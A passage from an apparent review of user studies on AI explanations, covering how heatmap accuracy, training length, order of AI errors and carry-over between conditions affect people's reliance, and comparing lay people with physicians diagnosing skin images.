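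Baer and colleagues see a threshold in these figures, somewhere between 100 and 70 percent, below which further errors in the heatmap make little difference. The flat stretch at the bottom may instead be a floor effect. Accuracy fell by .066, then by .081, and then had almost no room left to fall, because participants at the 70 percent level were already close to guessing. Testing more levels between 70 and 100 percent, as the team recommends, would help to decide between these interpretations.

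Few people in the group shown correct heatmaps scored close to its average of .690, because scores formed two clusters, one near chance and one well above it. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, which someone guessing would do about one time in 170. Nobody in the 70 and 55 percent groups got more than 15 right, and the standard deviation of scores in the 55 percent group was close to the .112 expected from guessing. Correct heatmaps therefore made it possible to find the rule, but slightly fewer than half of the people who saw them found it.

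Baer and colleagues cannot explain why the others did not. Some of them may not have understood the format. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured patches and not the curve underneath.

Even in the group with perfect heatmaps, only 14 people could name the true rule afterwards, and another 31 named something else. Twelve of the 14 were among the 23 high scorers, so nearly half of those who predicted well named a wrong pattern or none. They may have learned which shapes went with which answer without being able to put it into words, and the team warns that abstract curves are hard to describe. Across the experiment, the wrong answers included the overall trend of the curve and the location of the highlighted area. The team had placed the bumps at random, so location had no connection with the class. Anyone who believed it did had been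 misled by the kind of accidental pattern that misleads a program trained on 20 examples.

Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 100 percent group, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70 and 55 percent groups, 40 and 37 percent agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict the AI.

### What 20 practice cases can establish

Baer and colleagues plotted each group's running average over the training trials. Only the 100 percent group rose above chance. The lower bound of its confidence interval passed .50 by trial 7 and stayed above it. The team concludes that when the ability to predict the AI developed, it developed early.

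A running average lags behind learning, though, because it includes the early guesses. Someone who guesses for ten trials and then makes no more mistakes will average only about 75 percent after 20. The 85 percent group was never distinguishable from chance during training, yet it scored .625 on the test, clearly above chance for 51 people. Some participants in the group had probably learned something late in the practice phase, and others might have done so with more practice.

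The poor scores at 70 and 55 percent could therefore mean that such heatmaps are useless, or that 20 trials were too few for people to learn to use them. The second explanation seems plausible for the 70 percent heatmaps. If the bump is symmetrical, a 30-point strip shifted by nine points still covers the peak, so a person who already knew the rule could often have read off the answer. Participants had to discover the rule from misplaced strips, which is much harder. Telling half of them the rule beforehand would show whether imperfect heatmaps only fail to help people discover a rule or also fail to help them apply it.

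The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so, as the team acknowledges, it is unclear whether the bad heatmaps carried no usable information or drew attention away from the right place. People may also improve through practice alone. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), errors fell by 11.3 percent between practice and test for people who saw no explanations. They fell by 14.5 percent with explanations that people could act on, and by 9.3 percent with "placebic" ones, which are explanations in form only. *CoAX* (2026), a forward simulation study using tables of data, included a group without explanations. Its 335 participants had 20 training trials, split into two sessions with a break between them, and each session ended with 36 test trials.

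For some tasks, 20 cases is far too few. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, taught 142 people without medical training to spot broken hips on X-rays. The study didn't use AI, but its feedback was similar to a perfect heatmap, since people who answered wrongly saw the image again with arrows pointing to any fracture. Novices tested beforehand were right 55.9 percent of the time. Different groups then practised on 200 to 1,280 images, with the largest number spread over two days. Even after 1,280 images, the average novice was less accurate than radiologists in their first two years of training.

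The best novices did much better. The Melbourne team estimated that the top five in each group would match the trainees after 1,037 images and fully qualified radiologists after 1,121, or about 52 minutes of practice. Researchers who stopped after 20 images would probably have concluded that lay people cannot learn the task.

The choice of practice cases mattered as well as their number. People who practised only on difficult images, 62 of them shown four times each, were less accurate afterwards than people who had seen 200 images chosen without regard to difficulty. This is a problem for researchers who fill a short practice phase with difficult cases. Novices kept improving during the test, when they no longer got feedback, so the test trials also served as practice.

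Spotting fractures on X-rays is a skill that improves with exposure, whereas the rule about peaks and valleys in Baer's curves can be stated in one sentence and used as soon as someone works it out. The two clusters of scores look more like some participants finding the rule and others missing it than like participants at different stages of gradual learning. More trials would give those who missed the rule more chances to find it, but someone who has settled on a wrong idea, such as the overall trend, might stick to it for another hundred curves.

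*Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025) followed learning over more trials, asking 458 people to predict the next symbol in a sequence 80 times and removing the AI after 40. People learned faster with explanations than with the AI's advice alone or no AI, and performed better once the AI was removed. The benefit was much smaller on the harder versions of the task, which presumably need the most practice. A null result from a short session on a hard task is therefore weak evidence that people can't learn from an explanation.

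A positive result from a short session is more informative. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation learned more than people who got minimal feedback on their answers, both in an experiment with 221 participants and in a replication with 270. But such results cannot show that the learning lasts, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) acknowledges about its own short-term gains. Not every study finds learning, either. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), participants did better while they had an AI's help but were no better than at the start once they lost it, and explanations helped them no more than predictions alone.

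Results can reverse over longer periods. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that gave evidence for its view, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 percent on average while they were using it. By week four, their accuracy without it was 15.3 percent lower than at the beginning, a decline that a single-session study would have missed.

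*Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Bernardo and Seva, 2023) found that people's use of explanations changed over three days. Each day, 103 participants identified species in 25 photographs with an AI's help. On the first day, how useful participants found the explanations was strongly tied to how much they trusted the AI, with a model coefficient of 2.43. By the third day, the coefficient had fallen to 0.68. In interviews, participants said they first scrutinised the explanations to learn the system's limits and later treated them more as a cue.

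Few studies give participants this much time. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 experiments on people working with AI. The typical experiment had one session, no practice trials, 30 test cases (the median) and no feedback on the right answer. When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

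Baer's participants had generous training by the standards of that literature, but their experience was still roughly that of someone trying a new app for fifteen minutes. This is reasonably close to the experience of an amateur using a mushroom app on a first walk, but far from that of a clinician who has used the same software every working day for a year.

### Where the AI's answers come from

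The Kraków team could at least show people explanations of a working classifier, including any oddities the explanation methods introduced. But the model was right 99.97 percent of the time, so it made too few errors for a study of overreliance, and the team could not know how correct its explanations were. Rani and colleagues' study had a similar limitation, because they tested their chatbot system on 55 news items and removed the six it got wrong. Outside the experiment, about one in nine of its answers on such items would have been wrong, and people who had learned to rely on it would have been misled.

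A classifier deliberately left imperfect, like the one in Linz, produces real errors for the explanation methods to work on. This is the most realistic way to see what a heatmap looks like when the AI is wrong. It gives researchers less control, because they can only choose among the mistakes the model happens to make. Such a model may also fail differently from a finished product.

Simulation gives researchers full control, which Baer's graded heatmaps required, but it loses the connection between a wrong answer and its explanation. In a trained model, whatever caused the mistake may also show up in the heatmap, for instance as highlighting on the background. Baer's heatmap strips were shifted by a fixed distance regardless of the curve's shape, and the answers were always right. The team notes that real methods may produce other kinds of errors, such as systematically biased attributions,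 and that these could affect people differently.

*INSIGHTS* (2026) found something of a compromise for the same kind of data by fitting a very simple model to the actual share prices of Microsoft, Amazon and GE. The model predicts each value from the previous one plus some noise, so the researchers knew the rule, as Baer and colleagues did, but the curves recorded real events. Participants first had a short introduction to reading graphs and answered a comprehension question. However, such a simple model hardly needs explaining, and participants may have brought their own opinions about Amazon.

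Baer and colleagues would like the next experiment to vary the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. The simulated AI could then behave like a program trained on too few examples, which is the other kind of limited training data. It might classify curves by whether they end higher than they start, with a heatmap that shows this accurately, and the researchers could see whether participants object. In the present task, participants would have no more grounds to object than the Singapore participants had with "Type 1" mushrooms, so the researchers would first have to restore some of the domain knowledge they had worked to remove.

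## Order effects: insect identification and face recognition studies

An order effect is a change in responses caused by the sequence in which people see cases, conditions or advice. It can distort results by making an AI look less reliable than it is, or by making the worse of two explanations look like the better one. But users outside the laboratory also see an AI's successes and mistakes in some sequence, so an order effect may itself be a finding that researchers want to generalise.

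### Cases, conditions and advice

The order of cases determines when people see the AI fail. An AI that is right on 80 percent of cases could make its mistakes at the start, at the end or throughout the session. People who see mistakes at the start may form a low opinion of the AI and then adjust that opinion too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A primacy effect occurs when early cases influence people's opinion more than later ones, and a recency effect occurs when the latest cases influence it more. Whatever mistakes the AI makes, people also get better with practice and more careless with fatigue, so the same photograph may get a different response in position 35 than in position 3.

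People's opinions of an AI can drift even when its accuracy stays constant. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed a simulated face detector that was right 80 percent of the time in each of three rounds. Participants thought it was less accurate in the third round than in the first. When the AI instead sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, again with 80 percent accuracy throughout, participants thought it was improving. The researchers guess that face detection errors are obvious and memorable, whereas people reading passages gradually come to agree with the AI's choice of important words.

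The order of conditions matters when one person sees several types of explanation. This design compares each person with themselves, which removes differences in ability between groups, but what people learn under one condition carries over to the next. Someone who has learned from explanations how an AI works still knows it in a later condition without explanations. A preliminary study for *CoAX* therefore never put the no-explanation condition in the second session. This created a smaller problem, because all the results without explanations came from people's first session, when they had the least practice. *Incremental XAI* (2024) gave each participant only one type of explanation, since people tend to stick to the first picture of the AI that they learn.

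It also matters whether people judge a case before or after they see the AI's advice. Those who see the advice at once may start from it and look for reasons to agree, while those who answer first may defend their own judgement. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two sequences with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Radiologists who had to answer first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Radiologists who saw the advice at once were only marginally more accurate, even though the AI outperformed the radiologists, because they also followed its mistakes. The sequence made hardly any difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

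In most reliance studies, people answer before they see the AI's advice, so these studies may understate how much users follow an AI whose answer is on the screen from the start. The evidence from lay people is mixed, though. Of the three earlier lay experiments that Fogliato and colleagues discuss, one found that people performed slightly better when they answered first, one found no difference, and one found that answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice.

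Advice still influences people who answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own assessments and then, on average, moved about halfway towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. The paper calls this anchoring, but moving halfway towards an equally good adviser is also sensible. In *First Impressions* (2026), consumers' attitudes to products moved more towards an AI summary when they saw it before other people's reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position. Researchers have also tested the effect of showing an AI's advice first with images of skin conditions.

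### Insects, with the errors first or last

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) reports an online experiment that varied the order in which participants saw cases. Of the 111 people whose responses were analysed, 55 had taken at least a year of university entomology courses and 56 were novices, mostly computing students. Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name and a heatmap that supposedly came from an AI.

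In fact, an entomologist on the team had taken the photographs, written the labels and highlighted the parts of each animal that she would use to identify it. She made 19 of the 40 labels correct. Half of the participants saw the correct labels first, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. For each photograph, participants rated how appropriate the highlighting was and how confident they were that the label was right. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

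Among participants with training in entomology, those who saw the errors first trusted the system less on average than any other group. Those who saw the correct labels first began with fairly high trust and lost it as the errors appeared, and 21 of these 28 people described that decline in their own words. For the 27 trained people who saw the errors first, the system labelled the last 19 photographs correctly, but only 8 of them said their trust had risen. Another 11 said they had distrusted it throughout, and 5 said their trust had fallen. One had noticed the improvement but found the early mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

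The order did not significantly affect the novices' average trust or how that trust changed. They overestimated the system's accuracy in either order, while the trained participants' estimates depended heavily on the order.

The obvious explanation is that the novices could not tell when the labels were wrong. All 40 names looked plausible to them, so they could not notice a run of right or wrong answers and form an impression of the system from it. The heatmaps may have made this worse, because the entomologist had highlighted the parts an expert would look at even where the label was wrong. When the system called a metalmark butterfly a brown argus, the heatmap still highlighted sensible parts of the butterfly. Every wrong answer came with what the Linz team, writing about mushrooms, called a reassuring explanation.

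If Nourani and colleagues had recruited only lay people, as most reliance studies do, they would have concluded that the order of errors doesn't matter. A company designing identification software for entomologists might then have released an unreliable early version, expecting users to forgive it once it improved. Recruiting 5,000 novices instead of 56 would only have made the wrong conclusion about order look more certain. Finding no effect among lay people who cannot check the cases is no evidence about specialists who can check them.

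By the same reasoning, lay people might be good stand-ins in tasks whose answers they can assess. Nourani and colleagues note that novices might react as the trained participants did if they could judge the errors correctly. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the team recruited the two groups separately and they differed in more than their knowledge of insects. Computing students, for example, may think better of software.

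The orders were also extreme. In a random shuffle of the 40 photographs, the chance of all 19 correct labels coming first would be about one in 131 billion. Participants never had to identify an insect or act on a label, so the experiment shows how first impressions affected trust but not how they affected decisions. Even the effect of order on trust narrowly missed significance in the final questionnaire (p = 0.055).

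### Lay people who could check the answers

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a later experiment that did include decisions. University students used a search tool for 30 cooking videos to decide whether the kitchen staff were following certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool used a real AI that recognised some ingredients and actions well and others badly. Four of the rules exposed its strengths and four its weaknesses, and the researchers put one set or the other at the top of the list of rules. Half of the participants also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each of the tool's answers.

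The team analysed answers from 110 students, who needed no special knowledge to recognise everyday things such as a carrot in a video. In this study, the order did affect lay people. Those who saw the AI's strengths first got more of the rules wrong, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at.

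Explanations did not remove either effect. They made participants more confident that they could predict the AI's output, but their predictions were correct 59.9 percent of the time with explanations and 60.1 percent without. Early errors made people better at the task and worse at judging the AI, so measuring only one of these would have given a misleading picture of which order is preferable.

### Correcting boxes around blurred faces

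Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, doubted that such results apply to explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct an AI's bad explanations to supply data for improving it. If early impressions made people careless or too suspicious, their corrections would be less useful.

The team ran two online experiments with a total of 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face, with a box showing where a fictitious AI had located it. The box served as the AI's explanation for deciding that the picture contained a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Some boxes fitted the face exactly, some overlapped it by 25 percent, and some missed it. The team had tested the images on other people beforehand to select easy and difficult ones.

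In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 images in a single session. Overall, 60 percent of the boxes were right, but the errors came at different times for different groups. In the second, 354 people did two sessions of 40 images, with a five-second wait in between while the AI supposedly updated itself using feedback from all users. The table gives the share of boxes that were right.

| Group | Experiment 1, first half | Experiment 1, second half | Experiment 2, first session | Experiment 2, second session |
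|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 40% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Decreasing | 80% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

In the first experiment, the three groups saw the same images in different orders. In the second, the groups had first sessions of different quality and then the same second session, so the experiment tested whether participants' impressions of the old version would persist after the update.

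The team measured the quality of people's corrections by how much of the true face area their final box covered. In the first experiment, the averages were .76 for the increasing group, .75 for the constant group and .76 for the decreasing group. In the second session of the second experiment, all three groups scored .78. Order made small differences to how well people handled right and wrong boxes, but these differences followed no consistent pattern, and the team thinks they may be noise.

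Agreement with the AI was the overlap between the person's final box and the AI's. Order affected agreement only in the first experiment, mainly on difficult images where the AI's box was wrong. On those images, agreement was .19 in the increasing group, which had seen most of the errors early, and .24 in the other two groups. On easy images, it was between .13 and .15 in all three groups.

In the first experiment, half of the wrong boxes overlapped the face by 25 percent and half did not touch it, so a person who corrected every wrong box perfectly would still score .125 for agreement. People therefore corrected the AI almost completely on easy images, regardless of the order. On difficult images, the gap of .05 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is a large part of the small amount of agreement above .125. The team interprets this gap as a slight primacy effect, in which early errors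 made people rely less on the AI when they were unsure.

In the second experiment, average agreement in the second session was .63, .62 and .61, and the first session had no significant effect on it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that the AI has changed. The groups' questionnaire ratings of trust and perceived accuracy also did not differ in either experiment.

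### Whether the studies conflict

Pesenti and colleagues object to the cooking experiment because its participants chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the AI. They also criticise an earlier face study, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), in which 153 crowd workers reviewed three rounds of 30 images. The AI's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent, fell from 90 to 70 percent, or stayed at 80 percent. Participants noticed the direction of change, but it had no significant effect on their trust at the end. Pesenti and colleagues point out that this study varied accuracy only between rounds and asked only for opinions, which are often a poor guide to what people do. They cite the insect study but do not criticise it separately.

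These criticisms are fair if the question is how well people correct an AI's explanations, but they give no reason to think the earlier results are wrong. A comparison of the designs suggests that the studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do.

| Participants and task | AI's accuracy, early and late | How easily participants could check a case | What order did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, insects | All right then all wrong, or the reverse | Rarely possible | No significant effect on trust |
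| Trained people, insects | All right then all wrong, or the reverse | Usually possible | Errors first lowered trust |
| Students, cooking videos | Strong topics then weak ones, or the reverse | Possible, but slow | Errors first led to fewer mistakes |
| Crowd workers, clear faces | 70% to 90%, or 90% to 70% | At a glance | No significant effect on final trust |
| Online participants, blurred faces | 40% to 80%, or 80% to 40% | At a glance, except on difficult images | Errors first slightly lowered agreement on difficult images |

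Most of these results fit a pattern in which first impressions matter when people can recognise errors but find it time-consuming or difficult to check each case. A student who wants to know whether a carrot appears in any of 30 videos must either watch them or trust the search tool, so the tool's reputation affects what the student does. A person looking at a clear face can see where the box belongs without relying on the tool's reputation. The only clear order effect in Pesenti's experiments appeared on difficult images, where people needed help. Novices who cannot recognise any errors have nothing to base a first impression on.

 

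This pattern is fitted to existing results, so other differences between the studies could also explain them. For example, the size of the switch ranged from a complete change between right and wrong labels to a change of 20 percentage points. An experiment that varied the blur and the size of the switch separately would show which matters more.

Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a major problem for explanatory interactive learning. That seems right for faces, which nearly everyone can recognise expertly. But one of their examples of the method's value is an X-ray classifier that relies on irrelevant background cues. Most X-rays would be difficult for lay people, and some for radiologists too, so the slight effect on difficult images may be the more relevant result there.

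### How carry-over can reverse a comparison

Carry-over between conditions can distort results more than first impressions, because it can persist even when the order of conditions is carefully balanced. In a hypothetical experiment on identifying mushrooms, people who see only heatmaps score 70 percent and people who see only similar images score 66 percent, so heatmaps are better by 4 points.

Each participant now uses both heatmaps and similar images, in two blocks, and half start with each. Everyone gains 2 points from practice by the second block. Participants who start with heatmaps also learn which parts of a mushroom to look at, which adds another 12 points when they move on to similar images. Those who start with similar images learn nothing that helps them with heatmaps.

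| Order | Score with heatmaps | Score with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps first | 70% | 66 + 2 + 12 = 80% |
| Similar images first | 70 + 2 = 72% | 66% |
| **Average** | **71%** | **73%** |

Similar images now appear better by 2 points, although they are worse for anyone who uses only one type. The practice gain has cancelled out because it helped each type equally. The carry-over has not, because it ran in one direction. In general,

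measured difference = true difference + (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / 2,

where the differences are the score with heatmaps minus the score with similar images, *c*₁ is what heatmaps add to a later block with similar images, and *c*₂ is what similar images add to a later block with heatmaps. Here that gives 4 + (0 − 12) / 2 = −2. More participants would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Analysing only the first block recovers the true difference, 70 against 66 percent, because participants have nothing to carry over yet. However, the researcher loses half of the data and has to compare different people again. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) includes this check. Its 128 participants interpreted visualisations of an AI's behaviour both with and without written explanations, and those who began without explanations gained more when they received them. Explanations raised perceived understanding by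 0.352 in the full data and by 0.349 in the first block alone, so carry-over had not produced that result. The effect on perceived trust was no longer detectable in the first block, perhaps because it depended on people comparing the two conditions, or because the smaller comparison was too weak to detect it.

### What randomised order fixes

Researchers usually deal with order effects by randomising the order for each participant or by counterbalancing, which means using every chosen order equally often. If everyone sees the same mushroom last, researchers can't tell whether participants misjudged it because it was hard or because they were tired. Varying the order puts it early for some people and late for others, so tiredness affects the average results for all the mushrooms about equally.

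Honeycutt and colleagues (2026) used counterbalancing well. In their first experiment with textbook passages, all participants saw the passages in the same order, so the AI may have seemed to improve because the later passages were easier. The team repeated the experiment with the three groups of passages in every possible order, and participants still thought the AI was improving. By contrast, Pesenti and colleagues shuffled their images once for each group and showed everyone in the group that sequence. This keeps the experience uniform, but a quirk of one sequence could be mistaken for an effect of rising or falling accuracy. Brunswik's criticism of sampling people but not situations also applies here, because each group saw only one sequence.

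Even a perfectly randomised experiment averages results over orders, and that average may not describe any participant. In the insect study, trained participants either started with some trust and lost it or distrusted the system almost from the beginning. Averaging the two groups would give a moderate level of trust that fits neither.

The effect of random order also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is right on 60 percent of cases, as in Pesenti's first experiment, the chance of at least one error in the first five cases is about 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵). If a mushroom app is right on 95 percent of photographs, the chance is about 23 percent. Nearly all participants would be warned early that the AI makes mistakes, unlike most app users, so the experiment could underestimate overreliance on the app.

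In real use, errors also come in runs. A forager may repeatedly photograph a species that the app misidentifies while it is in season, and an update can suddenly change an app's accuracy. In explanatory interactive learning, the algorithm usually picks the cases it is least certain about, so people correcting it see unusually difficult cases from the start.

Designers can sometimes shuffle the sequence of cases in the product as well as in the laboratory. Pesenti and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for order effects within a debugging session, where the average over randomised orders does describe what users will experience. The designers of an app like Forestly can't control the order of a forager's finds. Researchers would have to record the sequences of right and wrong answers that real users get, replay a sample of them to participants, and report the results for early and late errors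 separately.

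## Skin images shown to lay people and to primary care physicians

The insect study compared people with and without training, but it measured only their opinions of the system. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians make diagnoses from photographs of skin, with and without an AI's help. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the main figures that DHInsights reports for that version in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match those in the preprint.

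The best-known finding is that lay people followed an AI's written explanations whether they were right or wrong, while physicians were hardly misled. But the two groups did not do the same thing, so this is not direct evidence of how far lay participants can stand in for clinicians.

### Two groups with different tasks

Lay participants saw 12 photographs and said whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Half of the photographs showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin. Beforehand, they had a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, a melanoma checklist that covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). They also answered two practice questions with feedback.

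Physicians typed their three most likely diagnoses in order, and the program suggested completions from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the 12 photographs they saw showed atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer).

The groups also had different AIs. The lay participants' AI only had to distinguish melanomas from moles, and it was right about 85 percent of the time in the team's own tests. The physicians' AI had to recognise 34 diseases, and its accuracy averaged only 48 percent over the four main ones. The team then chose the photographs so that each lay participant saw the AI give ten right answers and two wrong ones, and each physician saw about 9.5 right and 2.5 wrong. This was close to the real accuracy of the lay participants' AI, but it made the physicians' AI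 seem much more accurate than it was.

Each participant received one of four kinds of help:

- The prediction alone, with the AI's confidence in it.
- A heatmap made with Grad-CAM, the method that the Linz team had used for mushrooms.
- Three similar photographs from the AI's training data, two with the same skin tone as the case and one with a different tone. All three had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted.
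- Free text from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images. It received the photograph and the AI's diagnosis and wrote a few bullet points explaining that diagnosis.

GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings. It gave reasons that somebody might have for the diagnosis, and these could match what had determined the classifier's output only by luck. The team had three dermatologists rate the explanations for "correctness", by which they meant how well each explanation fitted the photograph. The team also asked GPT-4V only for reasons in favour of the diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

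The similar photographs were one-sided in the same way. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on incomes and biographies, similar cases revealed the AI's mistakes mainly when the AI had got those cases wrong too. Here every similar photograph had the label the AI predicted, so it could raise doubts only by looking unlike the case being judged.

### How lay people used the advice

Some participants judged each photograph before and after seeing the AI's output. Their accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The table shows the change in percentage points between each person's first and second answers.

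| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Free text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The types of help rank in the same order in every column except the middle one, where the order is reversed. The more a type of help improved answers when the AI was right, the more it harmed them when the AI was wrong. An explanation that helped people judge the advice would improve answers in the first case without harming them in the second, and none of the three did.

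The differences between rows are less certain than they look. Free text scored 4.8 points higher than the prediction alone when the AI was right and 6.5 points lower when it was wrong. Neither difference was significant by itself, but the two together were (p = 0.032), which supports the view that free text makes people follow the AI more, whether it is right or wrong.

One of the photographs that misled people showed an unusual-looking but harmless mole that the AI had called a melanoma. GPT-4V's text said that the mole's two halves did not match, which was partly true. Asymmetry is the first item of the ABCDE rule, which participants had learned a few minutes earlier and GPT-4V had been instructed to follow. Participants could therefore check the text against the rule, but this could not reveal the error because harmless moles can also be asymmetrical. Short training can thus make people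 feel able to assess an explanation when they are not.

Xu and colleagues suggest that reading a story in ordinary prose takes less effort than reading a heatmap or comparing photographs. The quality of the text seems to have mattered little. When the AI was right but the dermatologists had rated its explanation as poor, free text still improved people's answers by about 9 points more than similar photographs and about 11 points more than heatmaps. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

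People's confidence rose by only about 1.5 points on average with the AI's help. But when the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy less well among people who had read free text than among the others. This mismatch is arguably worse than the loss of accuracy, because a person who has been misled but feels unsure may still ask a doctor.

The fall of 21.1 points is larger than the rise of 13.4 partly because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. People who are right 70 percent of the time without advice can gain at most 30 points from good advice but lose up to 70 from bad advice. If unaided accuracy was about 70 percent on both sets of photographs, free text produced 44 percent of the possible gain (13.4 of 30.3 points) and 30 percent of the possible loss (21.1 of 69.7). In that case, lay people were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad than the raw figures imply, though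 still far from good at it.

The average also combines different gains on moles and melanomas. Accuracy on moles rose by 11.1 points, meaning fewer false alarms, while accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which was not significant. If only one photograph in 20 showed a melanoma, the average gain would be nearly 11 points instead of 6, even though the effect on each kind of photograph would be the same.

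### How the share of AI errors decides the result

Both figures for free text are changes from the same starting point, the participant's own unaided answer. With ten right predictions and two wrong ones, they combine to (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7, which is the overall gain that the team reported. The same calculation works for any other mix. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the net change in accuracy is

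13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) = 34.5*p* − 21.1,

which is zero when *p* is about 0.61. Below that, lay people do worse with the AI and its text than alone.

The same method gives 23.2*p* − 14.6 for the prediction alone, and the difference between the two formulas is the effect of adding the text.

| Share of cases the AI gets right | Free text, compared with no AI | Prediction only, compared with no AI | What the text adds |
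|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| 83%, as in the experiment | +7.7 | +4.8 | +2.9 |
| 90% | +10.0 | +6.3 | +3.7 |

So a team that showed lay people an AI that was right half the time would report that it harms them and that explanations slightly increase the harm. A team whose AI was right nine times in ten would report a large benefit, which explanations increase. The proportion of errors, which the researchers choose, can therefore determine whether the average effect is positive or negative, whereas the mix of cases in the invented mushroom example changed only the size of the effect.

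Splitting AI advice roughly evenly between right and wrong, as the mushroom and insect studies did, gives an experimenter enough errors to observe overreliance. Xu and colleagues had only two errors per person. Wrong advice hurt lay people more than right advice helped them, but they still gained overall. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior member of the team, attributed this gain to the AI's accuracy, telling Zewe, "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

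The formula assumes that people respond to each piece of advice in the same way however often the AI is wrong. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) provides a test of this, though with physicians and without explanations. The researchers randomly gave doctors one of two AIs. One was right 47 percent of the time. The other was the same system with a random 65 percent of its mistakes corrected, which made it right 84 percent of the time. Nobody told the doctors how accurate their AI was, but they learned the right diagnosis after each case.

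Primary care physicians ranked the right disease first 13 percent of the time alone, 22 percent with the weaker AI and about 31 percent with the stronger one. The gain roughly doubled, from 9 points to 18, as the AI's accuracy rose from 47 to 84 percent. A formula of this kind predicts this result if wrong advice barely lowers these doctors' accuracy.

Primary care physicians did, however, respond slightly more to the stronger AI. On the 236 images where both AIs gave the same answer, they changed their diagnoses in response to it 54 percent of the time with the weaker AI and 61 percent with the stronger. Lay people might also grow warier of an AI that was wrong half the time, if they could tell. They would then gain less from right advice and lose less from wrong advice. If the gains and losses shrank in proportion, the break-even point would stay at 0.61, and lay people would still lose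 at 50 percent accuracy, but by less.

The AI's accuracy may also affect fairness. Groh and colleagues found that the weaker AI widened the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin by about 5 points, even though the AI was about equally accurate on both. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was right about 79 percent of the time, the gap narrowed from 4.6 points to 2.9. That change could easily be due to chance, so the contrast between the studies is only suggestive.

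### Physicians resisted wrong advice, and much of the right advice

Without help, physicians put the right disease first in 11.5 percent of cases and among their three diagnoses in 16.1 percent. With the AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of their first diagnosis barely changed, whichever kind of help they had.

Free text helped the physicians least, adding 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. That is true of the averages, but the difference was not significant, as DHInsights also notes. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions (four kinds of help in two orders), averaging 19 in each. With groups this small, a study can easily miss the difference between an explanation that does some good and one that does some harm.

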